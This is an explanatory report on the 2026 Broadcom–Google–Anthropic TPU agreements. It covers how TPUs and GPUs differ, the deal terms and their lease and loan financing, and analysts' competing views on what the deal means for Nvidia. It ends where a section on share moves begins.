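# Does the 2026 Anthropic–Google–Broadcom TPU Deal Threaten Nvidia's Dominance?

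## What are TPUs and GPUs, and what does Nvidia's dominance consist of?

Nvidia, an American company that started out making graphics chips for computer games, supplies most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. In October 2025, Bloomberg's *Google’s TPU Chips Find an AI Sweet Spot Decade After Debut* (2025) described the industry as still "almost entirely commanded" by Nvidia. Google designed the tensor processing unit (TPU) for its own use and now also rents and sells TPUs to others. In April 2026 Broadcom, the chip company that develops TPUs with Google, disclosed agreements that extend its work for Google and give Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a very large supply of TPU computing from 2027. Whether that threatens Nvidia depends partly on the chips and partly on what "dominance" means.

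### What an accelerator does

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. To answer a request, a computer turns the request into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer of the model, which does much the same. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying one grid of numbers by another. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids takes a billion multiplications, but none of the million results depends on any other, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can work on many of them at once. Such chips, called accelerators, do this work far faster than an ordinary processor.

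Fetching numbers from memory can take more time and energy than multiplying them, so TPUs are designed to fetch less often. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes how they do this with a "systolic array", a grid of arithmetic units. The chip reads a number from memory once and passes it from unit to unit, and each unit multiplies it and adds the result to a running total. In Trillium, the 2024 TPU generation, the grid measures 256 by 256 units, according to *TPUv7*, a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), so one read can feed up to 256 multiplications. TPUs also use less precise numbers of 16 or 8 bits, with which AI models still work well.

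The GPU, or graphics processing unit, was designed to draw images, which requires doing the same small calculation for millions of points at once. In 2007 Nvidia began letting programmers use this ability for other purposes through a software platform called CUDA. GPUs are still fairly general, and the same product can simulate weather, render a film or train a language model. A TPU is a custom accelerator, a chip designed for one large company's needs (also called an ASIC or, by Broadcom, an XPU). It has no graphics hardware and suits programs that consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Nvidia's recent GPUs also contain units for multiplying matrices, so the two kinds of chip are more alike than their names suggest.

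Accelerators are used to build AI models (training) and to run the finished models to answer requests (inference). In training, thousands of chips process an enormous body of data, compare the model's guesses with the right answers and adjust its weights, often for weeks or months. This requires a lot of computing power, as well as fast links between the chips because they must keep exchanging results. In inference, a language model usually writes one small piece of text at a time, and the chip has to read weights from memory again for each piece. Fast memory and short delays therefore matter more in inference than in training, a contrast that Google Cloud's *8th generation TPUs* also draws.

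In April 2026 Google split the TPU into two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that either chip can do both jobs, but each is more efficient at its own. He adds that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, so Google had to guess the demand for inference several years ahead. Guessing wrong is the usual risk of a specialized chip, because a more general one adapts more easily if models change in ways the designers did not foresee.

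### From design to rented computing

Nvidia designs its GPUs, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the processors. Companies such as SK Hynix and Samsung supply high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. A step called advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit.

Nvidia's large customers often buy whole racks. According to the Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), one rack of Nvidia's newest system holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, which work together as a single computer. It also uses 576 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, eight for each GPU. Patel and colleagues point out that Nvidia earns a margin on the ordinary processors, switches, network cards, memory and cabling as well as the GPUs.

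Google decides the TPU's architecture. Broadcom turns it into a design that a factory can make, adds its own circuits for moving data at high speed, and manages manufacturing and packaging at TSMC and other suppliers. Google then buys the TPUs through Broadcom at a price that includes a "hefty" margin for Broadcom, though Patel and colleagues put that margin well below what Nvidia earns on a whole system. Broadcom no longer does all of this work. According to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, it reportedly co-designed the 8t, while the Taiwanese company MediaTek took the lead on the 8i. With either partner, Google still depends on TSMC, as Nvidia does.

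Most AI companies rent much of their computing from hyperscalers, which run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or from smaller specialists such as CoreWeave. Google rents out both TPUs and GPUs. In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), called Nvidia's GPUs "a core part" of the company's range. By November 2026 Nvidia's newest racks were running at Google Cloud, CoreWeave, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius, according to TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*. Google is therefore both a competitor and a customer of Nvidia.

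Nvidia has invested in several specialist cloud companies, including CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. Patel and colleagues argue that these investments give the companies a reason to keep TPUs out of their data centers.

### Why companies count in gigawatts

Large computing deals now come with a figure for electric power. In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would get more than a gigawatt of capacity from Google, with access to up to a million TPUs, Bloomberg reported. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The October figures work out to about a kilowatt per TPU, presumably including its share of the networking and cooling. The April 2026 agreements added about 3.5 gigawatts.

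One reason for the habit is that electricity is scarce. Vahdat calls power, and not only the supply of chips, "a binding constraint" in data centers. According to Patel and colleagues, power was the main thing holding Google back in late 2025, even though Google had more control over its chip supply than other hyperscalers. Google worked around the shortage partly through cryptocurrency miners, who already had electricity contracts and the equipment to use the power.

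Patel and colleagues put the useful life of a GPU cluster at four to five years, while a lease on a large data center typically runs for 15 years or more. A building will probably house several generations of chips, so its power supply is a better guide to its size than the number of chips in it at any one time. A contract for 2027 can also specify an amount of power before anyone knows exactly how many chips will use it.

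Gigawatts measure a data center's power capacity, however, not how much computing it does. According to Vahdat, Google's eighth-generation TPUs deliver up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation. By that figure, a data center that switched to the new chips could do up to twice the work with the same capacity in gigawatts.

### How the TPU left Google

According to Patel and colleagues, Google realized in 2013 that deploying AI at any scale would force it to double its number of data centers, so it developed the TPU to avoid building them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, dates the first TPU to 2015. Vahdat (2026) recalls in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google wanted the chip for internal tasks such as voice recognition and translation. Google has rented TPUs to outside customers through its cloud since 2018, but for years it did not push the business hard.

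| Year introduced | Google | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | First TPU, for inference inside Google | |
| 2017 | Second generation, the first that could also train models | |
| 2018 | Third generation; cloud rental begins | |
| 2022 | | Hopper |
| 2024 | Trillium (sixth generation) | Blackwell |
| 2025 | Ironwood (seventh generation) | |
| 2026 | TPU 8t and TPU 8i (eighth generation) | Vera Rubin |

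The October 2025 deal with Anthropic changed both the scale and the form of the TPU business. Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic would rent about 600,000 of the million TPUs through Google's cloud and buy the other 400,000 directly from Broadcom, in finished racks, for sites that Google does not run.

In April 2026 Pichai announced that Google would deliver TPUs to a select group of customers for their own data centers. Deliveries began in the second quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. Google also sells TPUs through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone (IEEE ComSoc, *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*). In late October Oracle (2026) and Google announced that Oracle's cloud would offer TPUs too. Hale (2026) reports in *'The next generation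 of AI will require a diverse range of compute'* that Oracle will be the first rival cloud to do so, with a launch planned for 2027.

Customers in these sales get more than a chip. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, described a "TPU system" to investors as an assembled whole with hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). This brings Google's way of selling much closer to Nvidia's.

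Google said in April 2026 that the 8t and 8i TPUs would be generally available later in the year, but in mid-November Google Cloud still listed both as "coming soon", along with two new variants, the 8tx and the 8i Max. Ironwood was still the newest TPU generally available. Nvidia was by then shipping Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Colette Kress, whom Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) identifies as interim chief executive, said Vera Rubin was "off to an explosive start". Kress took over from the founder, Jensen Huang, who still ran the company when the April deal became public.

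### Four tests of dominance

Nvidia's dominance can mean that it receives most of the money spent on accelerators, that its chips do most of the world's AI computing, that it can charge far more than its chips cost to make, or that most developers write software for its platform first. These advantages often go together, but a company can have some without the others.

Share of accelerator revenue is probably the easiest of these measures to estimate, because listed companies publish their sales, but it tends to overstate Nvidia's dominance. When Google uses a TPU for its own search engine, the only sale is the one its suppliers make to Google, at a lower margin than Nvidia's. Such internal use is large, since Google allots capacity to its own frontier AI development before it serves cloud customers, according to Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers*.

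Renting also complicates the count. Patel and colleagues valued the 400,000 TPUs that Anthropic was to buy at about $10 billion, or $25,000 each, and the contract for the 600,000 it was to rent at $42 billion, or $70,000 each. The rent also has to cover the building, the electricity and operating the machines. The same chip can therefore bring in nearly three times as much revenue when rented, and an analyst who counts only chip sales will miss the rental revenue.

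Share of installed computing power avoids this problem by counting the capacity of every accelerator in service, whoever owns it. If Google and Nvidia's customers install equal amounts of computing power but Google pays half as much, Nvidia has half of the new computing power and two-thirds of the revenue. This share is hard to measure because outsiders have to estimate how many TPUs Google runs, and a chip's rated speed is a poor guide to the work it does. Patel and colleagues' rule of thumb is that Nvidia's GPUs reach about 30% of their theoretical peak in training. The share also changes slowly, because chips from earlier years stay in use.

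A high gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the product, suggests that buyers lack a good alternative or that chips are scarce. The margin can come under pressure before a rival has delivered anything, because a customer who can credibly threaten to leave can bargain. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had already saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips this way, without deploying any TPUs. They thought Nvidia was protecting its position by investing in AI companies instead of cutting its prices. If they are right, a customer's real costs can fall while Nvidia's published margin stays the same.

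Nvidia's CUDA is the default software platform more because of habit and convenience than money. Many open-source libraries run efficiently on CUDA from the start, so a team that uses them has less work to do on Nvidia's chips than on anyone else's. The largest buyers can hire engineers to do that extra work. Anthropic employs compiler specialists who used to work at Google, and Patel and colleagues expected it to write its own low-level code for TPUs. An enormous order from Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of what a university laboratory or a bank would choose. Nvidia could keep nearly all of its small customers and still lose a large share of the world's computing power if a few big customers switched to other chips.

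Nvidia's sales can rise even as its market share falls. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that buyers spend $100 billion on accelerators in one year, including $90 billion with Nvidia, and $200 billion the next year, including $160 billion with Nvidia. Nvidia's share drops from 90% to 80% and its rivals' sales quadruple, but its own sales rise by 78%. If the market stopped growing, the same loss of share would reduce Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia could also keep its share of computing power by cutting prices, in which case competition would reduce its margin first.

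## What did Broadcom, Google and Anthropic agree to in April 2026?

On April 6, 2026, Broadcom disclosed three agreements. Two are contracts with Google, one for future TPUs and one for parts for Google's racks. The third gives Anthropic about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027. Many reports conflated the three, and some gave an end date for Anthropic's capacity that Broadcom had not stated.

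### The three agreements

Broadcom described the deal in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice that listed American companies file with the securities regulator about important events. Under a "Long Term Agreement", Broadcom will develop and supply custom chips for future generations of Google's TPU. Broadcom gave no volumes and did not claim to be Google's only partner. MediaTek reportedly took the lead on the TPU 8i, so the agreement protects Broadcom's place in the TPU program but does not necessarily give it the whole program.

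Under a "Supply Assurance Agreement", Broadcom will supply networking and other components for Google's next-generation AI racks "through up to 2031". A shortage of network parts can delay a data center just as a shortage of processors can. "Up to" means 2031 is the latest the agreement can run, and it may end sooner. The wording is ambiguous, so the date could also apply to the agreement on future TPUs. Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026) applies it to both agreements, while CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* applies it only to the components.

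In a separate paragraph, Broadcom said that the three companies had expanded an existing collaboration and that from 2027 Anthropic will "access through Broadcom" about 3.5 gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity. The wording matters because Anthropic also rents TPUs through Google's cloud. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) describes a newer approach that Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, in which it leases the chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings operated by other companies. The first such data center opened in 2026.

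Anthropic (2026) announced the deal on the same day but gave its capacity only as "multiple gigawatts", most of it in the United States. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, called the deal the company's largest compute commitment so far. Anthropic attributed the deal's size to its growth. Its run-rate revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion.

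### Nothing in the filing ends Anthropic's capacity in 2031

According to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, Broadcom will supply Anthropic with the 3.5 gigawatts "from 2027 through 2031". The subheading of Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* can be read the same way, because it gives a 2031 end date under a headline about Anthropic. However, the article itself links that date to Google's future TPUs.

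Broadcom gave a starting year for Anthropic's capacity but no end year. An end in 2031 is unlikely because Anthropic later signed equipment leases with Broadcom that run for five years, according to Global Data Center Hub. A rack that arrives at the start of 2027 would stay under lease until early 2032, and the leases on later racks would end after that.

### A condition and several gaps

Broadcom said that how much of the expanded capacity Anthropic uses depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success", but did not define the phrase. It may refer to a contractual right for Anthropic to take less capacity if its revenue disappoints, or it may be only a warning to Broadcom's shareholders that a very young customer has promised to buy a great deal and might not be able to.

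In April, the condition was a good reason not to count the 3.5 gigawatts as certain sales. It was a weaker reason by October, because Anthropic had signed leases by then. Global Data Center Hub, citing the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, reports that the leases Anthropic had signed but not yet started, for all kinds of computing and buildings, rose from about $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to about $321.4 billion on June 30, 2026. Under its separate cloud agreement with Google, Anthropic must also pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts that minimum at about $114.5 billion through July 2033.

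The companies did not publish a price in April. Broadcom reported the agreements under "Other Events", a heading for voluntary disclosures, and attached no contracts. Some of the contracts became public with Anthropic's prospectus in October, but the price of each pod (a large group of connected TPUs) was blacked out (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

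Neither company said how many chips. The October 2025 deal worked out to about one kilowatt per TPU, and at that rate 3.5 gigawatts would power about 3.5 million TPUs. The number will be smaller if the next generation draws more power per chip.

Broadcom also did not name the "operational and financial partners" the companies were still talking to. These talks were important because Anthropic was not going to pay cash for the racks.

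### From one gigawatt to 3.5, or to five

The April deal was the third large one in about six months, after the October 2025 agreement and a further order for racks. In December 2025 Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told investors that Anthropic was the customer behind a $10 billion order for TPU racks and had since placed another for $11 billion. The $10 billion matches Patel and colleagues' estimate for the TPUs Anthropic was to buy directly.

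According to Tom's Hardware, the 3.5 gigawatts come on top of the gigawatt due in 2026, which would bring the total to about 4.5. In June 2026, however, Broadcom cited five gigawatts for Anthropic from 2027. If this were in addition to the 3.5, Anthropic would have 8.5 gigawatts due from 2027 onward.

The five gigawatts most likely include the 3.5. In April Broadcom called the 3.5 gigawatts "part of" a larger amount of next-generation TPU capacity that Anthropic had committed to. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, also from June, lists only one agreement with Google and Broadcom, for five gigawatts. The remaining 1.5 gigawatts may reach Anthropic through Google's cloud, or Anthropic may have enlarged its order after April.

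### What would 3.5 gigawatts cost?

Analysts at Mizuho, a Japanese bank, estimated that Anthropic's TPUs would bring Broadcom $21 billion in 2026 for roughly one gigawatt. At the same price, 3.5 gigawatts would cost about $73 billion. The price is plausible because Patel and colleagues' figure of $25,000 per TPU, at one kilowatt each, comes to $25 billion per gigawatt.

Anthropic committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, about 1.7 times the $73 billion figure, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, an October 1 Reuters story carried by KSL.

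Interest explains part of the gap. The $73 billion is a purchase price, while lease payments are spread over years and include interest to whoever financed the purchase. If Anthropic's rent repaid the full price in equal quarterly installments over five years at 6% interest, the payments would total about $86 billion, leaving about $40 billion unexplained.

The lease may cover more than 3.5 gigawatts. Five gigawatts at Mizuho's price would cost $105 billion, and with the same interest the payments would total about $122 billion, very close to the reported figure. But the newer TPUs may also cost more per gigawatt, so the match could be a coincidence. In an earlier financing, lenders committed $34.5 billion for somewhat more than one gigawatt of TPU systems. At that rate, 3.5 gigawatts would cost somewhat less than $121 billion before interest. Because the pod prices are redacted, outsiders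 cannot tell how much of the difference comes from capacity and how much from price.

The TPU lease payments in the October prospectus have also been reported as $161.2 billion. The $125.2 billion figure is safer because it has a definite term and purpose. The higher figure may include other leases, or changes Anthropic made before it filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on October 26. Anthropic was signing contracts quickly at the time, and agreements made or amended after June 30 added about $245 billion to its minimum obligations across all suppliers, according to Global Data Center Hub.

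Separately from the $125.2 billion, Anthropic says in the prospectus that it expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional TPU capacity, which suppliers including Google will deliver between 2028 and 2031. Zinner reports that the amount depends on pricing, how much capacity arrives and how Anthropic deploys it. Anthropic therefore leaves the estimate out of its table of contractual commitments. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a much larger total, but that figure covers all of Anthropic's computing and is a poor guide to its TPU spending.

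### Who buys the racks

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. It can still obtain tens of billions of dollars' worth of TPUs because other companies buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how the first of these arrangements works. Investors led by Apollo-managed funds agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this transaction. The vehicle buys TPU racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks. They release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so they never lend much before the equipment that secures the debt is in place.

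The debt has three parts, with different protection for the lenders:

| Part | Amount | Interest | Repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

The gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B gives some idea of what Broadcom's guarantee is worth. Epoch AI treats it as an upper limit because the A2 lenders are also repaid first. The B lenders lent $4.5 billion without that guarantee, so some investors were willing to rely on Anthropic and the resale value of the racks.

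Racks from this financing were already going into service in August 2026, so at least part of it probably pays for the earlier orders rather than the 3.5 gigawatts. The April deal got its own financing vehicle on October 26. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), a new company will buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. At Mizuho's price per gigawatt, $63 billion would buy three gigawatts, but at the price in the earlier financing it would buy a little over 1.8, or about half of the 3.5.

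In both cases Anthropic owes the rent, but the borrowing is on the vehicle's books and not on Anthropic's, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* points out for the $34.5 billion.

### Paying rent with notes

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic part of the rent. Under a contract that took effect on March 31, 2026, a week before the public announcement, Anthropic can issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes (written promises to repay a debt), about a third of the $125.2 billion. Rijo reports that the notes can cover only the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under its equipment lease, and that Broadcom never pays out cash. In effect, Anthropic gives Broadcom a note instead of paying that quarter's rent.

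The credit is expensive, with notes normally carrying 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Each quarter, the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid. At 9%, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.31 billion in three years.

Broadcom can bring in another lender to take its place, and the notes can convert into Anthropic shares, according to KSL. Anthropic does not expect to issue any notes before its listing. In April 2026, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more.

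Broadcom is therefore Anthropic's supplier and potentially one of its larger creditors. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that this creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect its access to computing. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was already using its balance sheet on a massive scale and that Broadcom was "having to follow suit". Anthropic may have chosen TPUs for their speed or price, but it also got a supplier willing to back its debts, which makes the deal harder to interpret as evidence about the chips.

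### Who loses if Anthropic needs less

If demand for Claude falls short but Anthropic still has money, Anthropic bears most of the loss because it has to pay rent on racks it does not need, unless the "commercial success" condition releases it. The default terms suggest that any release would be limited. KSL reports that certain missed payments or other breaches could make a large part of the lease payments due immediately, and could also limit Anthropic's ability to use the $42 billion of notes to pay them.

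If Anthropic cannot pay, Broadcom and some of the lenders could bear the loss. In the $34.5 billion vehicle, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Suppose the vehicle has borrowed the full amount, Anthropic defaults before repaying any of it, and the racks sell for $15 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders are owed $30 billion, so they receive the $15 billion from the sale and another $15 billion from Broadcom. The B lenders lose their entire $4.5 billion. If the racks sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would get back $2 billion.

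Cape Fear Advisors found in Broadcom's June quarterly report that the company's guarantee is limited to $29 billion. In the example, the A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion. The risk to Broadcom is largest once the lenders have paid for most of the racks, and it shrinks as Anthropic pays rent.

Broadcom has promised the $63 billion vehicle "residual value support", which means it will make up some of the difference if the equipment turns out to be worth less than an agreed amount. The support equals the first-lien debt, which has the first claim on the equipment. It does not cover the second-lien debt, which is repaid later and to which only Blackstone has committed so far. The companies did not publish the split between the two kinds of debt, so Broadcom's maximum loss on this vehicle is unknown, though it is below $63 billion. Any notes Broadcom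 had accepted as rent would add to its losses.

Google carries some of the financial risk of the data centers being built for Anthropic. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, according to Epoch AI. The companies lease the space to Fluidstack, a data center operator, which leases it to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. In that case, it can also take over the lease at one site, Lake Mariner in New York.

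These guarantees are most likely to cost Broadcom money in a general slump in demand for AI computing, because Anthropic would be more likely to default and used TPU racks would sell for less. Broadcom would also lose orders from Anthropic, which should be its largest buyer of computing equipment in 2027. Broadcom expects AI chip revenue of about $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and twice that in 2028, KSL reports. Both these forecasts and the guarantees depend heavily on whether Anthropic keeps growing.

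## What did analysts and the press argue in April 2026?

In April 2026, analysts and journalists could draw on Broadcom's filing, Anthropic's announcement and several months of earlier debate about TPUs. They did not know the deal's price, and most details of the leases and loans came out only later in the year.

Much of the early commentary had little to do with Nvidia. Barchart (2026) quoted analysts from William Blair, JPMorgan and Jefferies on what the deal meant for Broadcom. Sebastien Naji of William Blair saw the deal as assurance that Google would not leave Broadcom for "customer-owned tooling", in which a company does more of its own chip design and deals directly with the factory. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan thought demand for Broadcom's custom chips was growing, and Blayne Curtis of Jefferies expected a steady minimum of TPU orders. Sur and Curtis both set a target price of $500 for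 Broadcom's shares, about 50% above the closing price on April 7.

These firms sell research and trading services to investors. JPMorgan also recommended Nvidia's shares in November 2025, according to finanzen.at's *NVIDIA Aktie*. A bank that likes both companies probably does not expect Broadcom's growth to come mainly at Nvidia's expense.

### The case that Nvidia was in danger

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the brokerage DA Davidson, estimated that TPUs could capture 20% of the AI market over a few years, which would make them a business worth roughly $900 billion. Fortune (2025) published the estimate on December 4, 2025, before the deal. Luria assumed that Alphabet would get serious about selling TPUs to other companies.

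The $900 billion is an estimate of what the whole business is worth, not of its yearly sales. If a fifth of the market is worth $900 billion, the whole market is worth $4.5 trillion, which was close to Nvidia's stock market value at the time. Luria may have taken a fifth of that value. Alphabet moved toward meeting his condition in April, when Pichai announced that Google would deliver TPUs to some customers' own data centers. But Luria's estimate covered "a few years", and that period had barely begun, so the deal could not show whether 20% was right.

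Morgan Stanley had also raised its forecasts in December. Brian Nowak, who covers Alphabet there, cited a colleague's estimate that buyers would take about five million TPUs in 2027 and seven million in 2028, with most going to Google and its cloud. At one kilowatt per chip, Anthropic's new capacity could power roughly 3.5 million TPUs, or 70% of the 2027 forecast. Either that forecast was too low, or deliveries to Anthropic will stretch well past 2027, or each new chip will draw much more than one kilowatt.

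The bluntest warning came on April 30, the day after four of the largest technology companies reported their results. In a segment about those companies' own chips on Marketplace (2026), an American business radio program, one guest said, "There is the potential for this to entirely disrupt Nvidia," and called it "a pretty significant risk". South, in *Wall Street Analyst Warns Hyperscaler Custom Chips Pose ‘Significant Risk’*, identifies him as Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research, which sells research to investors. Goldberg later also commented on Broadcom's financing for Anthropic.

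Goldberg was talking about hyperscalers' chips in general, including TPUs. According to South's summary, he argued that Nvidia's largest customers have the money and volume to design their own chips. Chris Miller, an economic historian at Tufts University and the author of *Chip War*, added on the same program that these companies want to depend less on Nvidia and to have chips that suit their particular needs. In the remarks South quotes, Goldberg spoke of a potential and gave no date or probability.

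South backs the warning with sales figures. Google Cloud's revenue rose 63% in a year to $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but that covers everything Google Cloud sells, including time on Nvidia's GPUs. Amazon's chip sales had reached more than $20 billion a year and were at least doubling annually. Nvidia's data center business took in $62.3 billion in a single quarter, or about $249 billion at a yearly rate. Amazon's chip sales were about 8% of that, though they were growing faster than Nvidia's data center sales, which had risen 75% in a year.

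Some of the press presented the Anthropic deal as an attack on Nvidia. IO+'s *How Anthropic and Google plan to challenge NVIDIA’s AI dominance* (2026) concluded on April 9 that Nvidia now faced "credible competition", because Google and Broadcom had shown they could build chips at the scale the biggest AI companies require. But most of the 3.5 gigawatts of capacity did not exist yet. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, also gave several contract terms without a source and linked the 2027 capacity to the seventh TPU generation, which Google had introduced in 2025. The article is therefore better evidence of how people talked about the deal than of its terms.

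### Futurum's "structural advantage"

Brendan Burke, who leads semiconductor research at the advisory firm Futurum, argued in *Anthropic’s Gigawatt-Scale TPU Deal with Broadcom Creates a Structural Advantage* (2026) that the fit between Anthropic's models and Google's chips mattered more than the amount of capacity. Anthropic has worked with Google since 2022. It can adapt Claude to features of the TPU, and Google can design later TPUs to suit Claude. Burke thinks a competitor cannot quickly buy a similar arrangement because the engineering takes years.

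The advantage Burke describes is Anthropic's over OpenAI and other AI developers, and it affects Nvidia indirectly. If Claude runs better on TPUs with each generation, Anthropic has less and less reason to spend on GPUs. Burke calls the deal a bet that TPUs will beat general-purpose hardware at running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. He credits the Ironwood TPU with a tenfold improvement on such work but does not give a baseline.

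Burke also estimated that Broadcom could supply 12 to 13 gigawatts of accelerators a year by 2030. Broadcom may account for about 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2026, so he assumed it would get a tenth of the wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) processed by TSMC's most advanced factories. Those factories could process 400,000 to 500,000 wafers a month by 2030, which would give Broadcom 40,000 to 50,000. Burke's estimate uses the top of that range and assumes that a megawatt of accelerators takes about 48 wafers.

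Burke's arithmetic is correct, but he chose the high end of his range. At 40,000 wafers the result is 10 gigawatts. He also assumes that Broadcom's share of TSMC's revenue equals its share of the most advanced wafers, and that Broadcom uses all of its advanced wafers for accelerators. Anthropic would have to share the output with Broadcom's other customers, which Burke says include Meta, xAI and OpenAI. If OpenAI is already designing chips with Broadcom, it has access to at least part of the supply chain that Burke considers hard to copy.

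Futurum discloses that it works or has worked for many technology companies, including some in the article. Burke holds no shares in any of them.

His colleague Nick Patience was less impressed by the deal. In Futurum Group's *Anthropic’s Google-Broadcom Deal*, which Futurum says it produced with the help of AI, Patience warns that Anthropic is becoming more dependent on Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude. This is a risk for Anthropic, but it would help Nvidia only if Anthropic responded by buying more GPUs.

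Patience also doubts that Anthropic can handle the work of developing custom chips, which took Google and Amazon years. That objection mostly doesn't apply to this deal, because Google designs the TPUs and Anthropic already uses them. It would apply better to a chip that Anthropic designed itself.

### The case that Nvidia would be fine

Stacy Rasgon, a chip analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, said on the same radio segment as Goldberg, "I don't really care who's winning or losing right now," and called it "the wrong question". He argued that AI agents had increased demand for computing so much that the industry could not keep up, so every credible chipmaker could sell whatever it produced. If so, a TPU sold to Anthropic doesn't reduce Nvidia's sales, because Nvidia can sell the GPU to another customer.

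South cites Nvidia's $95.2 billion of supply commitments to support Rasgon's argument. These are mainly promises to pay suppliers for parts and manufacturing, so they show how much Nvidia expected to sell. They would become a burden if customers switched to competitors.

Rasgon and Goldberg disagree less than they seem to, because Rasgon was talking about "right now" and Goldberg about what could happen. Nvidia could sell every chip it makes in 2026 and still lose business once supply catches up with demand. By then, Anthropic and others would have years of practice with other chips.

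Rasgon did think custom chips give customers bargaining power over Nvidia. In July he told Axios that a buyer wants "something in my pocket" when negotiating with Jensen Huang (*The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline*, 2026). This fits his April view if such bargaining lowers Nvidia's prices but not the number of GPUs it sells. His firm, Bernstein, was recommending Nvidia's shares a few months before his April comments, with an "Outperform" rating in November 2025, according to finanzen.at.

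Other commentators emphasized how badly Anthropic needed computing power. Its run-rate revenue had more than tripled in about three months, and Nvidia had few chips to spare. If Anthropic was taking whatever chips it could get, its order is weak evidence that it prefers TPUs. Patience reads the deal as a response to the shortage of accelerators. In the second half of 2025, Futurum Group surveyed 831 people who make decisions about chips, and 26% named the supply of accelerators as the main obstacle to expanding their data centers, slightly more than the 23% who named power and cooling. The survey supports his reading only loosely, because it covers many kinds of organization and most respondents named a different obstacle.

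Another argument was that Anthropic was adding capacity without dropping any supplier. Anthropic said in its announcement that it runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as TPUs. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* devoted a section to this and pointed out that Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner. Burke knew of the statement too, but thought Anthropic was using several kinds of chip to limit its risk while betting on TPUs for growth. The statement fits both readings because Anthropic did not say how much of its work each kind of chip does.

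Huang himself dismissed Anthropic as a special case.

### How the shares moved

Broadcom's shares rose about 3% in extended trading on the evening of April 6, after the announcement. The next day's trading was turbulent for unrelated reasons, because President Trump had set Iran a deadline for that evening. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) recorded the closing prices, and an earlier Briefing.com update those at 11 a.m. in New York:

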